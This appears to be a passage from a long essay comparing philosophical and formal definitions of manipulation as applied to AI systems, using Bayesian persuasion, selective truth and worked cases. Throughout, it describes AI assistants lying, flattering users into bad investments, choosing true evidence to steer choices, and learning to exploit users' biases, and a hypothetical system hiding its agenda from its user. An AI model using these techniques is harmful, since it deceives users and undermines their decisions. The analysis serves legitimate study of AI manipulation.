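Most AI developers define manipulation using some form of the bypassing account, usually with a list of methods. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) defines an output as manipulative if it is likely to convince people to change or reinforce their behaviour, beliefs or preferences, does so by exploiting cognitive biases and heuristics or by misrepresenting information, and is likely to subvert or degrade the autonomy, quality or integrity of their decision-making. Because the definition concerns what an output is likely to do, an evaluator can apply it without showing that anyone intended to manipulate or was actually manipulated.

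Following the bioethicist Jennifer Blumenthal-Barby, El-Sayed and colleagues distinguish bypassing a person's reason from countering it. A speaker counters someone's reason by stirring up an emotion or desire that the person is aware of but that goes against their own judgement. Countering includes the use of guilt and temptation, which a literal reading of "bypassing" would leave out. They also admit that rational persuasion and manipulation are hard to separate in practice, as when a fitness coach cites proven health benefits while also shaming the client's body.

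Their second condition partly overlaps with the Bayesian definition. Exploiting a bias is roughly what the Bayesian definition is meant to measure. But heuristics are short cuts, many of which lead to the right answer, and misrepresentation can mislead someone who has no bias.

The 2026 evaluation paper by Akbulut and colleagues keeps this list of methods but redefines manipulation as "deliberately circumventing or depreciating" a person's capacity to reason. "Deliberately" makes intention part of the definition again, and in the experiments the researchers supplied the intention by giving the model a covert goal. They hold that the process of manipulation is always harmful because it fails to respect the person's deliberation, even if it doesn't change her beliefs or actions. By contrast, under the process version of the Bayesian definition, a failed attempt isn't manipulation. Yet their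 description of rational persuasion is quite close to that version. They write that such persuasion succeeds only if the evidence survives the person's own rational scrutiny, whereas the Bayesian definition would use her counterpart's scrutiny instead.

In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic tells its models not to use techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses or otherwise bypass someone's rational agency. The word "otherwise" suggests that exploiting a weakness is one way of bypassing rational agency. If a model would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, Anthropic treats that as a sign that something has gone wrong. This keeps the useful part of the hidden-influence account by treating secrecy as a reason to suspect manipulation, but not as a necessary condition for it. People also exercise rational agency when they weigh up what they want, not only when they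 form beliefs, so Bayes' rule could make only part of the phrase precise.

The ban in Article 5 of the EU's AI Act sets more conditions. El-Sayed and colleagues quote a 2023 text of the ban, and the adopted version keeps the same elements. The ban covers "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". The technique must have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. They must make a decision they would not otherwise have made, and significant harm must result or be likely.

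Article 5 doesn't say what makes a technique manipulative, so the test depends mostly on the words about impairment. It compares the person's decision with what she would otherwise have decided, not with what a better reasoner would have decided. A true warning about coolant also leads the car buyer to a decision she would not otherwise have taken. The assistant avoids the prohibition only if its warning did not impair her ability to decide, and a court would need some standard of unimpaired judgement to determine that. A Bayesian counterpart could supply one where the decision depended on a probability.

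### Testimony, heuristics and the misuse of good arguments

Klenk argues in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* that the bypassing account counts some acceptable influence as manipulation and misses some actual manipulation. People usually accept testimony without deliberating about each statement once they judge the source to be credible, so the account, taken literally, would make ordinary expert advice manipulative. It would also wrongly include some prompts to use good heuristics. Someone who has to say which of two foreign cities is larger may pick the one she has heard of, which is sensible if large cities are more often in the news. A speaker who prompts her to do this bypasses her deliberation without wronging her. But charm and peer pressure, which most people would call manipulative when misused, need not bypass anyone's reasoning.

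Sunstein can use the word "sufficiently" to answer the objection about testimony, since a patient who chose her cardiologist with care has arguably engaged her judgement enough already. But an evaluator can't say how much is enough without some idea of when trust is warranted, which depends on how often the source is right. The Bayesian definition has an advantage here because the word of a reliable expert has a high likelihood ratio. A perfect Bayesian would update a lot on hearing it, so it doesn't matter how quickly the patient did. Recognising a city's name is evidence in the same way.

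Moti Gorin argues that manipulation need not bypass reasoning, because a manipulator can use rational persuasion. Suppose Irving wants Tonya to move to his town and knows that she responds to statistics. He gives her accurate figures on local salaries. If the salaries had been low, he would have given her figures on rents instead, and he would have used a false figure if it had worked better. Tonya reasons well and the argument she hears is a good one, but Irving chose it only because he expected it to persuade her.

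Gorin defines manipulation as influence that "deliberately fails to track reasons" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). He adds that this failure need not involve bypassing or subverting anyone's rationality. Massimo Renzo similarly holds that the manipulator uses the victim's reasoning to make it fall short. He includes cases where the victim does the right thing for the wrong reason.

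One might answer Gorin by separating the speaker from the influence. Irving is a manipulative person who, on this occasion, influenced Tonya legitimately. If she can check the salaries herself, it is hard to say how he has wronged her. But his disposition matters a great deal to anyone deciding whether to keep trusting him. A developer has to make the same decision about a model, and a model that gives good arguments only because they persuade people is likely to give bad ones when those are more persuasive.

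The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a different difficulty, that there are many kinds of reason. A person may have a reason in light of the facts or only in light of what she believes, and her moral reasons may conflict with her prudential ones. An account based on tracking reasons has to specify which kind it uses. The Bayesian definition can be read as doing this for beliefs. The relevant reasons are the hearer's prior and the evidence she has received, and Bayes' rule determines how strong they are. The definition has no comparable treatment of reasons to act.

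### Trickery and indifference in a system without intentions

Robert Noggle's trickery account, first published in 1996, focuses on the mental state the manipulator tries to put the victim in rather than on her reasoning. On this account, beliefs, desires and emotions each have norms, and a manipulator tries to get someone to violate them. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, a belief violates its norm if it is false, an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation, and attention if it dwells on what matters less for the person's choice. For example, Iago gives Othello a false belief and unfounded jealousy, and a guilt trip makes the victim feel guiltier than she should.

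Noggle's earlier account covers more than the Bayesian definition does, since Bayes' rule sets no standard for how guilty someone should feel. But the account had trouble with nagging and peer pressure, which need not produce any faulty mental state. His revised version, published in 2025, treats these as cases in which the victim acts against their better judgement, and defines manipulation in general as influence that works by inducing a mistake. The encyclopedia entry leaves open whether people who give in to pressure do act against their better judgement.

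The trickery account depends on the influencer's intentions, which makes it awkward to apply to AI. In *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, Klenk gives the example of software that tests two versions of a web page and automatically keeps whichever sells more. The winning page may contain a classic manipulative design even though nobody tried to trick anyone. Similarly, if a model's own behaviour is the source of the influence and the model has no intentions, the trickery account implies that no manipulation took place. Klenk rejects this conclusion and thinks such unintended manipulation may turn out to be a greater danger than people who use AI to manipulate on purpose.

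Under Klenk's alternative, the indifference account, influence is manipulative if the speaker aims at an effect and does not choose the means in order to reveal reasons to the hearer. A fraudster who writes to a parent as their child in distress wants money and will use whatever gets it; he doesn't particularly want the parent to make a mistake. The account also extends to systems without minds, because "aim" can be read as function. A recommender that offers the next video because doing so keeps people watching functions manipulatively, since the offer's function is not to show them reasons to watch.

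The exploitation clause in the Bayesian definition was a response to the same problem, and it also depends on why training produced a message, but it sets a stricter condition for calling the message manipulative. Suppose a company trains a sales assistant purely on revenue, and the assistant learns to give customers only accurate, relevant facts because they respond best to those. On the indifference account, the assistant manipulates all its customers because it gives them the facts in order to sell, whereas under the Bayesian definition it doesn't, because their Bayesian counterparts would have bought too.

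Which definition is better depends on its purpose. The indifference account identifies a dangerous system before it has misled anybody, so it may be the better guide for choosing a training objective. But it would be a very hard test for particular conversations to pass, because commercial models learn partly from human approval, and a developer could rarely show that a given sentence came from an aim to reveal reasons rather than from training on approval.

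### What she would endorse on reflection

Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, defines manipulation and deception by a statement's effect, regardless of the speaker's intentions or the hearer's reasoning. A statement is manipulative if it tends to move someone's choice further from the one she would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions, and deceptive if it tends to do the same to her beliefs. In semi-ideal conditions, she has been presented with all the relevant information available to humanity and has had enough time to think, given how hard the question is. Tarsney doesn't assume that she then reasons well or reaches the right conclusions. Researchers should be able to roughly create these conditions, so that they can find out what she would endorse without having to settle what is rational.

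Tarsney asks what a person would endorse, if she were fully informed, for someone in her actual circumstances. The word "endorse" avoids a familiar problem with asking what she would do herself if fully informed. She would then have no reason to look anything up, but she would still advise her less informed self to do so.

For a belief, Tarsney's definition works like the outcome version of the Bayesian one, but with a different target. The coolant warning moves the car buyer from 0.10 to 0.57. Suppose that published figures put the rate of the fault in such cars at 30%. Given that figure and the coolant record, she would reach 0.63 if she updated correctly, or 0.72 if she went on neglecting base rates, as semi-ideal conditions allow. Either way, the warning has brought her much closer to the belief she would hold on reflection, and she rejects a car that she would also reject on reflection.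 The honest assistant therefore doesn't count as manipulative, even without an exploitation clause. Neither does the rival dealer's assistant, because the definition doesn't depend on why a message was sent.

It can also count an honest speaker as misleading. Suppose an obscure service bulletin shows that the coolant entries come from a harmless leaking cap. A buyer who had read it would stay at 0.30, so the warning has moved the actual buyer from 0.20 below that figure to 0.27 above it. The assistant reported everything it knew, yet its statement was misleading. The words "tends to" weaken this objection a little, because one unlucky case is not a tendency. Tarsney would probably accept the rest, because he has argued that AI systems should meet stricter standards than people do, since they can produce misleading content in enormous quantities and people may come to rely on them as blindly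 as drivers rely on navigation apps.

He argues for a subjective standard in order to avoid paternalism. If a developer measured deception by whether people end up with the beliefs that the evidence supports, the standard would permit or even require a system to conceal evidence of a vaccine's side effects from someone likely to overreact to it. Telling such benign tricks from malign ones would require controversial judgements about rationality and about what is good for people, and in practice the developer would make them. This objection counts against the outcome version of the Bayesian definition, under which no trick that moves a biased person towards the Bayesian posterior is manipulation. It has less force against the process version with an exploitation clause, but the motorway story shows that it still has some.

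Tarsney's own definition has the corresponding weakness of ignoring the method of influence. A system that exaggerates the benefits of exercise would count as manipulative, because the user ends up with a belief about those benefits that she would not endorse. A system that frightens her into exercising without giving her any false belief would not count as manipulative if she would endorse the exercise on reflection. Tarsney replies to such complaints that we should be concerned with where people are led, and that shortcuts can lead them to wise choices.

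The definition also takes a lot of work to apply. An evaluator has to compare people's original opinions with their opinions after talking to the model, and both with their opinions after long and informed reflection, across many questions. Tarsney estimates that this would take thousands of hours of human work for a single model and calls it unrealistic at scale. He suggests training separate "defensive" systems that flag misleading AI statements and add the missing context. Using a Bayesian counterpart as the standard takes much less work when the likelihoods are known, because a computer can calculate what the counterpart would believe. This advantage largely disappears when nobody knows the likelihoods.

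### What she would want if the AI had done nothing

Another possible baseline is the hearer as she would have been without the AI. Max Harms's 2024 proposal, *Formal Faux Corrigibility*, tried to define mathematically what it would take for an AI system to leave people able to correct it. According to Byrnes (2026), in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, Harms did not know how to separate good counsel from manipulation formally, so he penalised both as a stopgap. The system compares a person's values with what they would have been had it done nothing, and it loses points for any difference. Harms acknowledged that this rule discourages a conversation about the history of philosophy.

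Byrnes objected that even plain facts change what people want. Harms answered in the comments that he meant only what people value for its own sake. Harms thought the system could tell him that a shop is closed, even though this changes his plan to go there. But it should not tell him harrowing stories about the suffering of pigs that change how much he cares about pigs, unless it does so to counteract some other pressure on his values. Byrnes then conceded that he might have overstated the objection.

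With that clarification, Harms's rule and the Bayesian definition apply to nearly opposite cases, since Harms's rule protects values and lets beliefs change freely. Combining them would keep the stopgap's worst feature. A person who comes to care more about strangers after reading a novel has usually not been wronged, and neither rule can explain why.

### Whether a precise definition exists

Byrnes doubts that any definition of manipulation will do what AI safety researchers want. He argues that the ordinary concept rests on a false picture of the mind. If Bob lies to Ahmed about what a button does and Ahmed presses it, we say that Bob was really responsible. We trace the action to Bob's free will rather than Ahmed's, and treat that will as if nothing had caused it. But people's desires do have causes, including their circumstances, their biology and everything that others have said to them.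 Byrnes adds that people tend to call influence "counsel" when they like it and "manipulation" when they don't.

A false picture can still point to something real, so Byrnes reviews attempts to find a "True Name" for manipulation, a definition precise enough to hold up even when a powerful system looks for ways around it. One attempt is Harms's baseline. Another compares what people conclude with what they would conclude after unlimited reflection in good circumstances, which resembles Tarsney's baseline but is more idealised. Byrnes takes this seriously, but questions whether such reflection has a definite result and has no idea how to train a system to care about something so abstract.

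Byrnes also considers requiring an AI to be indifferent to what people end up wanting. This matches ordinary intuitions fairly well, since the speaker would supply information and leave the rest to the hearer. But Byrnes thinks the most valuable thing advanced AI could do is explain important and unfamiliar truths. He thinks a system can't do that well unless it aims for people to understand, notices where they are confused and works out how to correct their misunderstandings. It would then be optimising for their beliefs, which are entangled with their desires.

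Byrnes's argument is narrower than its conclusion may suggest. He studies hypothetical AI systems with motivations loosely modelled on human ones, and declines to comment on language models. His test is also stricter than an evaluator grading today's chatbots needs, since the evaluator can use a definition that a superintelligence could evade. The Bayesian definition doesn't rely on free will, because it only compares two ways of revising a probability. But it avoids his main argument by leaving out desires, which are the part of the problem that worries him most.

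The commenters are more hopeful, although none of them provides the definition Byrnes is looking for. The researcher John Wentworth argues that any general intelligence has to divide its goals into subgoals. If the part working on one subgoal could freely overwrite the others, the whole would never accomplish anything complicated. Wentworth concludes that a working mind must contain some form of non-manipulation between its parts and that there may be a natural way to achieve it, though he admits that his argument doesn't identify one. Byrnes replies that human minds don't have such separate parts, and that people keep the larger goal in the background while they work on a piece of it.

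Another commenter proposes letting human judgement decide what counts as manipulation. The user tells the system not to do anything she would consider manipulative and to report doubtful cases. A sceptic replies with the hypothetical example of a system that is fond of pink ponies. The system could steer her away from the questions that would have exposed it without breaking the instruction as she understands it. She might never notice, though she would call this severe manipulation if she saw the situation from outside.

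One suggestion is that manipulation brings people to the same preference whoever they were at the start, while the result of counsel should depend on the person receiving it. A system manipulating people towards pink ponies, for example, would leave them all wanting pink ponies. An evaluator could test for this by running a system on many simulated users with different values and checking whether they all reach the same conclusion. Convergence would be suspicious on questions of taste or value, but it proves little on questions of fact, where good teaching also brings everyone to one answer.

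The reply closest to the Bayesian definition uses the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's principle that people should normally defer to their own future opinions. This is the martingale property in another form, since someone who expected her opinion to rise, and trusted the process that would raise it, should raise it now. But people don't defer to the opinions they will have when drunk or after someone has gaslighted them. The commenter calls a process of changing one's mind "legitimate" when the principle holds for it. Taking heroin fails this test for most people, who would refuse it even though they know they would want more afterwards. Unlike Bayes' rule, the test could in principle apply to values. The commenter grants that it names the distinction without explaining it, and Byrnes agrees that it is helpful but not a True Name.

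### Five cases compared

Five short cases show where the bypassing, Bayesian and semi-ideal definitions disagree.

An AI assistant with an excellent record falsely tells a car buyer that a garage has found an engine fault. In an example adapted from Sunstein, a father in a remote Nebraska town wants his adult daughter to visit. He reminds her that raising her was not always fun and that he may not live much longer. A cardiologist correctly tells a patient that two drugs are safe together, and she believes it at once. A man's friends openly tell him they will think less of him if he won't smoke with them. A chatbot that praises nearly every business plan praises one user's plan, and he puts his savings into it.

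In the table, "bypassing" has Klenk's simple meaning of influence that goes around conscious deliberation.

| Case | Bypassing | Bayesian | Semi-ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lie | Only if false information counts as undermining reason | No | Yes, if she rejects a car she would endorse buying |
| Guilt trip | Yes | No | Only if she would not endorse the visit |
| Expert testimony | Yes | No | No |
| Peer pressure | No | No | Yes, if he would endorse refusing |
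| Flattery | Unclear | Yes, if he knows that it praises nearly everyone | Yes, if he would not endorse investing |

The bypassing definition is wrong about expert testimony, for the reasons Klenk gives. A patient who believes a cardiologist without deliberating still has good grounds for her trust, and she would endorse her belief after reading all the research.

The daughter in Nebraska already knew everything her father said, so none of her probabilities need change, and a Bayesian who loved him as much might well go too. The Bayesian definition would apply only if guilt distorted one of her beliefs, for instance by convincing her that he was likely to die this year. Under the bypassing definition, he is manipulative because he appeals to an emotion, even if the emotion is deserved. The semi-ideal definition seems the most sensible here, because the answer then depends on whether she has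 neglected him by her own standards.

Neither the bypassing definition nor the Bayesian one counts peer pressure as manipulation. Like Tonya when Irving threatens to sulk, the man correctly predicts the scorn and weighs it against his health. Only the semi-ideal definition can count such cases as manipulation, and it counts his only if he would think smoking the worse option even with the scorn taken into account. An AI system has no group of friends to exclude him from, but it can invent one. Tarsney notes that language models can imitate large numbers of people on social media and give a false impression of what everyone thinks. If the man has no reason to suspect that the accounts share one author, his Bayesian counterpart will also believe the crowd is real, and the case becomes one of lying.

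The bypassing definition has difficulty with flattery because it has no rule for deciding whether a pleasant feeling has replaced someone's judgement or merely accompanied it. The Bayesian definition gives a clear answer if the user knows how readily the chatbot gives praise. Suppose he thinks his plan has a 0.3 probability of being good, and he knows that the chatbot praises 95% of good plans and 90% of bad ones. The likelihood ratio is about 1.06, so praise should raise his probability to 0.31. If it rises to 0.6 instead, nearly all of the increase is excess shift, and the exploitation clause is satisfied if training taught the chatbot to praise people because they overreact to praise. But if he wrongly believes that the chatbot is a strict critic, his Bayesian counterpart shares that belief and overreacts too, so the Bayesian definition misses that the chatbot has misled him about itself.

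The definition's most serious failure is that it doesn't count some lies as manipulation. Suppose the buyer knows that the assistant has reported a fault in 90% of faulty cars and in only 2% of sound ones. A reported fault then has a likelihood ratio of 45, which raises her odds that the car is faulty from 1:9 to 5:1, a probability of 0.83. If the assistant lies about a sound car, a buyer who updates perfectly will walk away from it, and the assistant has exploited no departure from Bayesian updating. The better the assistant's record, the more strongly a perfect Bayesian will believe its lies, so under this definition the most trusted systems have the most freedom to lie. A lie counts as manipulation only when the hearer believes it more than she should, as when someone trusts a stranger who would obviously say the same thing whether or not it was true.

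It is better to forbid deception separately than to change the definition so that the counterpart knows the statement is false. That change would count lies as manipulation, because the counterpart would ignore a lie that the hearer believed. But it would also count honest mistakes as manipulation, and the comparison would no longer show how well the hearer had reasoned with what she knew.

That separate rule needn't depend on what a model intends. Tarsney describes a 2021 proposal by Owain Evans and colleagues that AI systems should avoid "negligent falsehoods", statements that current systems ought to have recognised as too likely to be false. Such a rule covers the engine fault but not a politician's remark that "some people may have to pay higher taxes" under a plan that will raise everyone's. It should therefore also cover what a statement would lead an ordinary listener to infer. The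 rule also has to be separate from the definition of manipulation. Both DeepMind papers treat deception as a special case of manipulation, and a developer who did the same while adopting the Bayesian test would in effect permit any lie that could fool a perfect reasoner.

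## Judging selective truth that persuades a perfect Bayesian

A speaker who says only true things can still choose which ones a hearer learns, and a perfect Bayesian will update on whatever she learns. Selective truth means choosing true statements, or gathering true evidence, to produce a belief the speaker wants the hearer to hold. A rule against deception doesn't prohibit most selective truth, and the Bayesian definition doesn't classify most of it as manipulation.

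### The prosecutor and the judge

The standard example comes from *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011). A prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty, while the judge wants only the right verdict. Both start with a probability of 0.3 that the defendant is guilty, and the judge convicts if that probability reaches 0.5. The prosecutor decides whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to run and what to ask the experts. The law requires him to report the full result, and the judge knows exactly what he chose to investigate.

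If he investigates nothing, she acquits everyone. If his investigation always reveals the truth, she convicts the 30% who are guilty. His best choice lies between the two. It flags every guilty defendant, but it also flags 3/7 of the innocent ones, perhaps because it relies on a test that often gives false matches. A flag is then 7/3 times as probable if the defendant is guilty as it is if he is innocent. The prior odds of guilt are 3 to 7, so after a flag they become

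3/7 × 7/3 = 1

Out of 100 defendants, 30 are guilty and 70 are innocent. The investigation flags all 30 who are guilty and 30 who are innocent, so a flagged defendant has a 0.5 probability of being guilty, and the judge convicts. If there is no flag, she knows that the defendant is innocent and acquits. She convicts 60 people, although she knows that only 30 are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get as many convictions as he could.

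No investigation could get the prosecutor more convictions. By the martingale property, the judge's posteriors must average 0.3, her prior. Every conviction needs a posterior of at least 0.5 and no posterior can fall below 0, so at most 60% of cases can end in conviction. The prosecutor reaches that limit because the judge's posterior is exactly 0.5 when she convicts and 0 when she acquits. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that a speaker can gain in this way quite generally, provided that he would benefit from changing the hearer's choice and that a slight change in her beliefs would not change it. The second condition usually holds when people choose among a few options.

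Under the Bayesian definition, the prosecutor does not manipulate the judge. The judge updates exactly as her Bayesian counterpart would, so her excess shift is zero. She ends at the Bayesian posterior, so there is no manipulation under the outcome version either. The rival definitions also fail to classify the case as manipulation, because the influence isn't hidden and the judge uses her reason throughout.

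A duty to disclose evidence doesn't help either. In *Brady v. Maryland*, the US Supreme Court held that prosecutors must hand over material evidence that favours the accused. This prosecutor could comply fully and still persuade the judge, because he arranged beforehand what evidence there would be. Kamenica and Gentzkow add that the outcome would be the same if he could withhold results, as long as he couldn't forge them and the judge knew which tests he had run. A Bayesian judge would then treat a missing result as evidence.

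An AI assistant that runs its own searches is in a similar position. Suppose a car buyer thinks each car she looks at has a 0.3 probability of being faulty, and she will reject a car if that probability reaches 0.5. A rival dealer's assistant could choose checks that flag every faulty car and three in seven of the sound ones. It could report every result accurately, explain its method in full, and still lead her to reject 60% of the cars.

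### A judge who neglects base rates

Bias can make the prosecutor's task easier. *Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (de Clippel and Zhang, 2020) extends the theory to hearers who update by other rules, including Grether's. Suppose the judge neglects base rates, with α = 0.5 and β = 1. She treats prior odds of 3/7 as their square root, about 0.65. A flag with a likelihood ratio of only about 1.53 now brings her to even odds, so the prosecutor can flag about 65% of the innocent. Out of every 100 defendants, she convicts about 76, of whom 30 are guilty and about 46 are innocent.

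The process version counts this whole investigation as manipulative. A perfect Bayesian who saw the flag would put the probability of guilt at 0.40 and acquit, so none of the 76 convictions would have happened. But the prosecutor can respond to a ban by returning to his original investigation, which passes the test, and still get 60 convictions. He would have chosen that investigation for a perfect Bayesian, so he isn't exploiting the judge's bias, even though a flag from it takes her to 0.60 rather than the perfect Bayesian's 0.50. In practice, a rule based on departures prevents only the 16 additional convictions, all of innocent defendants, and 30 other innocent people still go to prison.

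We can see the one way the last 16 are special by counting correct verdicts. Grether's rule gives the figures for the two biased judges.

| Investigation | Innocent defendants flagged | Convictions | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0% | 70% |
| Complete | 0% | 30% | 100% |
| Prosecutor's best for a Bayesian judge | 43% | 60% | 70% |
| Prosecutor's best for a judge who neglects base rates (α = 0.5) | 65% | 76% | 54% |
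| Prosecutor's best for a judge who underreacts to evidence (β = 0.5) | 18% | 43% | 87% |

The Bayesian judge is right 70% of the time whether or not the prosecutor investigates. The judge who neglects base rates is right 54% of the time, and would have done better to acquit everyone without listening. So the definition prevents exactly those convictions that leave the judge worse off than if the prosecutor had said nothing.

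The last row shows that a departure from Bayesian updating can also protect someone. To convince a judge who underreacts, the prosecutor has to run a better investigation, so the judge is right more often than a perfect Bayesian would be. De Clippel and Zhang find something similar for a shopper biased against a firm's product. The firm must recommend the product only to shoppers it suits unusually well, and up to a point this leaves the shopper better off than perfect updating would.

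The prosecutor can do better still against the judge who neglects base rates if he opens with an empty step, the kind Kobayashi analyses, which raises her belief in the defendant's guilt from 0.30 to about 0.40. He can then flag 81% of the innocent and convict about 87% of the time. Azrieli and Das (2026) prove in *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion* that he also gains from a sequence of investigations when the judge moves only part of the way towards the Bayesian posterior. This judge still has some doubt after an investigation clears the defendant, so the prosecutor can try again, whereas a Bayesian judge would be certain and could not be moved.

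A speaker must also find out what bias a hearer has, and *Learning to Persuade a Biased Receiver* (Pan, Tambe and colleagues, 2026) shows that it can do this with little loss. In the paper's model, a speaker such as an AI platform or assistant meets the same hearer many times and sees only what she does. She moves a fixed fraction of the way to the Bayesian posterior, but the speaker doesn't know the fraction. The speaker begins with evidence strong enough to persuade a hearer who barely updates, then weakens it in small steps until she stops doing what it wants. It loses little when the evidence is slightly too strong, but it loses the whole opportunity when the evidence is too weak. Compared with a speaker that knew her bias from the start, its total loss grows only as the logarithm of the logarithm of the number of meetings. A system could therefore use purchase records to learn how to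 exploit a departure from Bayesian updating, without asking anyone what they believe. The exploitation clause would cover such a system, because its training would explain its choice of evidence.

### One true figure out of two

The prosecutor leaves a Bayesian judge no worse off, but a true statement can harm a Bayesian. Suppose a saver is choosing between two funds. She expects the first to earn 1% this year and the second 2%, so she plans to buy the second. In fact the first will earn 1/2% and the second 2/3%. She overestimates both returns but ranks the funds correctly.

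An assistant that knows both figures gives her conclusive evidence about the second fund and says nothing about the first. She lowers her estimate for the second to 2/3, leaves the first at 1, and switches to the second. Her beliefs are now more accurate, but she will earn 1/6 of a percentage point less. If the assistant had told her both figures, or neither, she would have stayed with the better fund.

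Her Bayesian counterpart would switch too, as long as it had no reason to wonder about the missing figure. The process version therefore doesn't count the assistant as manipulative, even if it chose its one true statement to produce this mistake. The outcome version doesn't either, because she ends at the Bayesian posterior. Tarsney's definition works better here. The statement isn't deceptive, because it moves her towards the beliefs she would hold if fully informed. But it also moves her away from the choice she would endorse, so a habit of making such statements would be manipulative.

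What the saver should infer from the missing figure depends on what she knows about the assistant. If she knows that it has both figures, earns a commission on the first fund, and gave only the second figure, she should suspect that the first is poor, because a good one would have helped the assistant's case. If she thinks that the assistant knows about only one fund, she can infer nothing from the omission.

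### Sincere arguments with evidence left out

The assistant in the last example wanted the saver to make a mistake. People also leave out evidence to lead someone to what they believe is the right answer. In *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, Breakey (2023) imagines Anna and Bob discussing the ethics of abortion. Anna is strongly pro-choice. She knows some facts about fetal development that would probably make Bob wary of her position, but she doesn't mention them because she thinks he would be wrong to react that way.

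Breakey calls this "rational manipulation" and defines it by five conditions:

1. The persuader aims to convince the other person of a thesis.
2. She believes that the thesis is true and that reason supports it.
3. She knows of some accurate evidence that he might take as important evidence against it.
4. She deliberately leaves this evidence out, because she fears that it would mislead him.
5. He has no compelling reason to expect her to leave it out.

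The last two conditions exclude many cases. Someone who has five minutes and uses them on her best arguments hasn't suppressed anything, although Breakey thinks this excuse is weaker in a long conversation. Rational manipulation also doesn't occur when the listener should expect a one-sided case. Everyone knows that lawyers, salespeople and politicians argue for a side, and courts tell jurors that rules of evidence keep some facts from them. The judge in the prosecutor example should also expect a one-sided case, so on Breakey's account the prosecutor isn't manipulating the judge.

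Breakey argues that Anna wrongs Bob even if her thesis is true. Bob did not agree to let her filter what he hears, and she couldn't tell him about the filter without spoiling its effect. She also treats his judgement as something to bypass. Bob can't defend his new belief very well, since he may abandon it as soon as he learns the missing facts. He may then also stop trusting her.

The Bayesian definition does not count Anna's behaviour as manipulation, whether or not she is right about Bob. If he would have overreacted to the facts, she prevents the departure by leaving them out, and he updates properly on the arguments she does give. She chose her words because of a flaw in his reasoning, but the exploitation clause only applies to a departure that actually occurs. If he would have reacted correctly and Anna has misjudged the evidence, the facts reach neither Bob nor his counterpart, so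 the two still agree.

An AI developer might well approve of Anna. A model trained to bring people to correct views on vaccines or climate change could learn to leave out true facts that tend to confuse them. Every sentence it produced would be accurate and relevant, and its users would end up closer to the truth.

### Products that look better than they are

Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2025), in *When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation*, describe a platform that selects products instead of statements. It offers a user one product at a time and sets the price. Some products have what the paper calls "glossiness", an attractive look or a hidden cost that temporarily makes them seem better than they are.

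*A Model of Behavioral Manipulation* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version, sets out the details. Each product is either good, and never disappoints the user, or bad, and eventually does. Some bad products are glossy at first, and these don't disappoint her until the gloss wears off. Good products are never glossy. She updates on her experience by Bayes' rule, so the longer a product goes without disappointing her, the more she trusts it. Before AI, the platform knows no more than she does, but with AI it can tell from the behaviour of similar customers which products start out glossy.

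The platform's knowledge could help or harm the user, since the platform can use it to steer her away from bad products or towards glossy ones. If glossiness wears off quickly, glossy products bring little profit, and she is better off with the better-informed platform. If glossiness lasts, she is worse off and the platform earns more. In that case, a wider choice of products makes things worse for her, because the platform is more likely to have a glossy one to offer.

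A simplified calculation shows how large this effect could be. Suppose half of all products are good, half of the bad ones and none of the good ones are glossy, and the platform offers a glossy product whenever it has one. A user who ignores how the platform chooses its offers gives the product a 0.5 probability of being good. If the platform has two products, the correct probability is 0.375. If it has ten, it will have at least one glossy product about 94% of the time, and the correct probability is about 0.04.

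Users learn correctly from using a product, but they infer nothing about it from the platform's choice to offer it at that price. Acemoglu and colleagues call this the only behavioural bias in their model, and they attribute it to users not understanding that the platform knows about glossiness and can exploit it.

Whether this is a departure from Bayesian updating depends on why users fail to make the inference. One user may know that the platform studies customers like her and picks its offers for profit, but never consider what an offer implies. Her Bayesian counterpart knows the same things and does consider it, so the platform manipulates the user. Another user may not know that the platform has such data. Her counterpart doesn't know either and trusts the product just as much, so there is no departure.

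The model seems closer to the second case. Its users understand the old environment, in which the platform had no advantage, and have not realised that it has changed. On that reading, nothing in the model counts as manipulation under the Bayesian definition, although the paper was written to explain manipulation. An evaluator couldn't distinguish the two users by their purchases, and would have to ask them what they know about the platform.

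### Accepting the result

A defender of the definition could accept that selective truth is not manipulation when it works on a perfect Bayesian. Decision theory offers some support. Free information never lowers a Bayesian's expected payoff, judged by her own probabilities, because she can always ignore it. The judge is right 70% of the time with or without the prosecutor. If the saver's uncertainty about the second fund has a standard deviation of one percentage point, she should expect to gain about 0.08 of a point from learning its true return, which will usually confirm her choice but sometimes save her from a bad one.

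This seems the right conclusion about the prosecutor. The judge knows how the prosecutor works and loses nothing by listening to him. The 30 innocent defendants are the ones with a real grievance, which is that he ran a poor investigation when he could have run a good one. It would be odd for them to say he manipulated the judge.

It is much less convincing for the other speakers. The guarantee concerns what a hearer expects given her own view of how the information reached her, and that view may be wrong. The saver assumes she would have heard about the second fund whatever the news was. If the assistant speaks only when the news will send her to the worse fund, she loses every time she acts on the news. The platform's users make a similar mistake, and they are worse off when glossiness lasts.

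### Giving the counterpart more information

Another response is to give the Bayesian counterpart everything the speaker knows. A counterpart that knew both figures would keep the second fund, and one that knew about glossiness would refuse the glossy product, so both speakers would count as manipulative. The prosecutor still would not, because the prosecutor knows nothing about the defendant that the judge doesn't.

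The change works less well for Anna. She believes that a fully informed person who reasoned well would accept her thesis. If she is right, Bob ends up believing what such a person would, so whether she has manipulated him depends on whether she is right. But Breakey objects to her taking the decision away from Bob, which she does even if she is right. He also points out that people tend to overrate their own judgement, so a test that excuses anyone who turns out to be right will encourage many people who are wrong.

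This test would also be harsh for a language model, which has information on almost any subject a user might raise. Nearly every short answer leaves the user with different beliefs from those of someone who knew all that information. The exploitation clause could excuse a model that left things out to be brief. But, as with lies, the comparison would no longer measure how well the user had reasoned.

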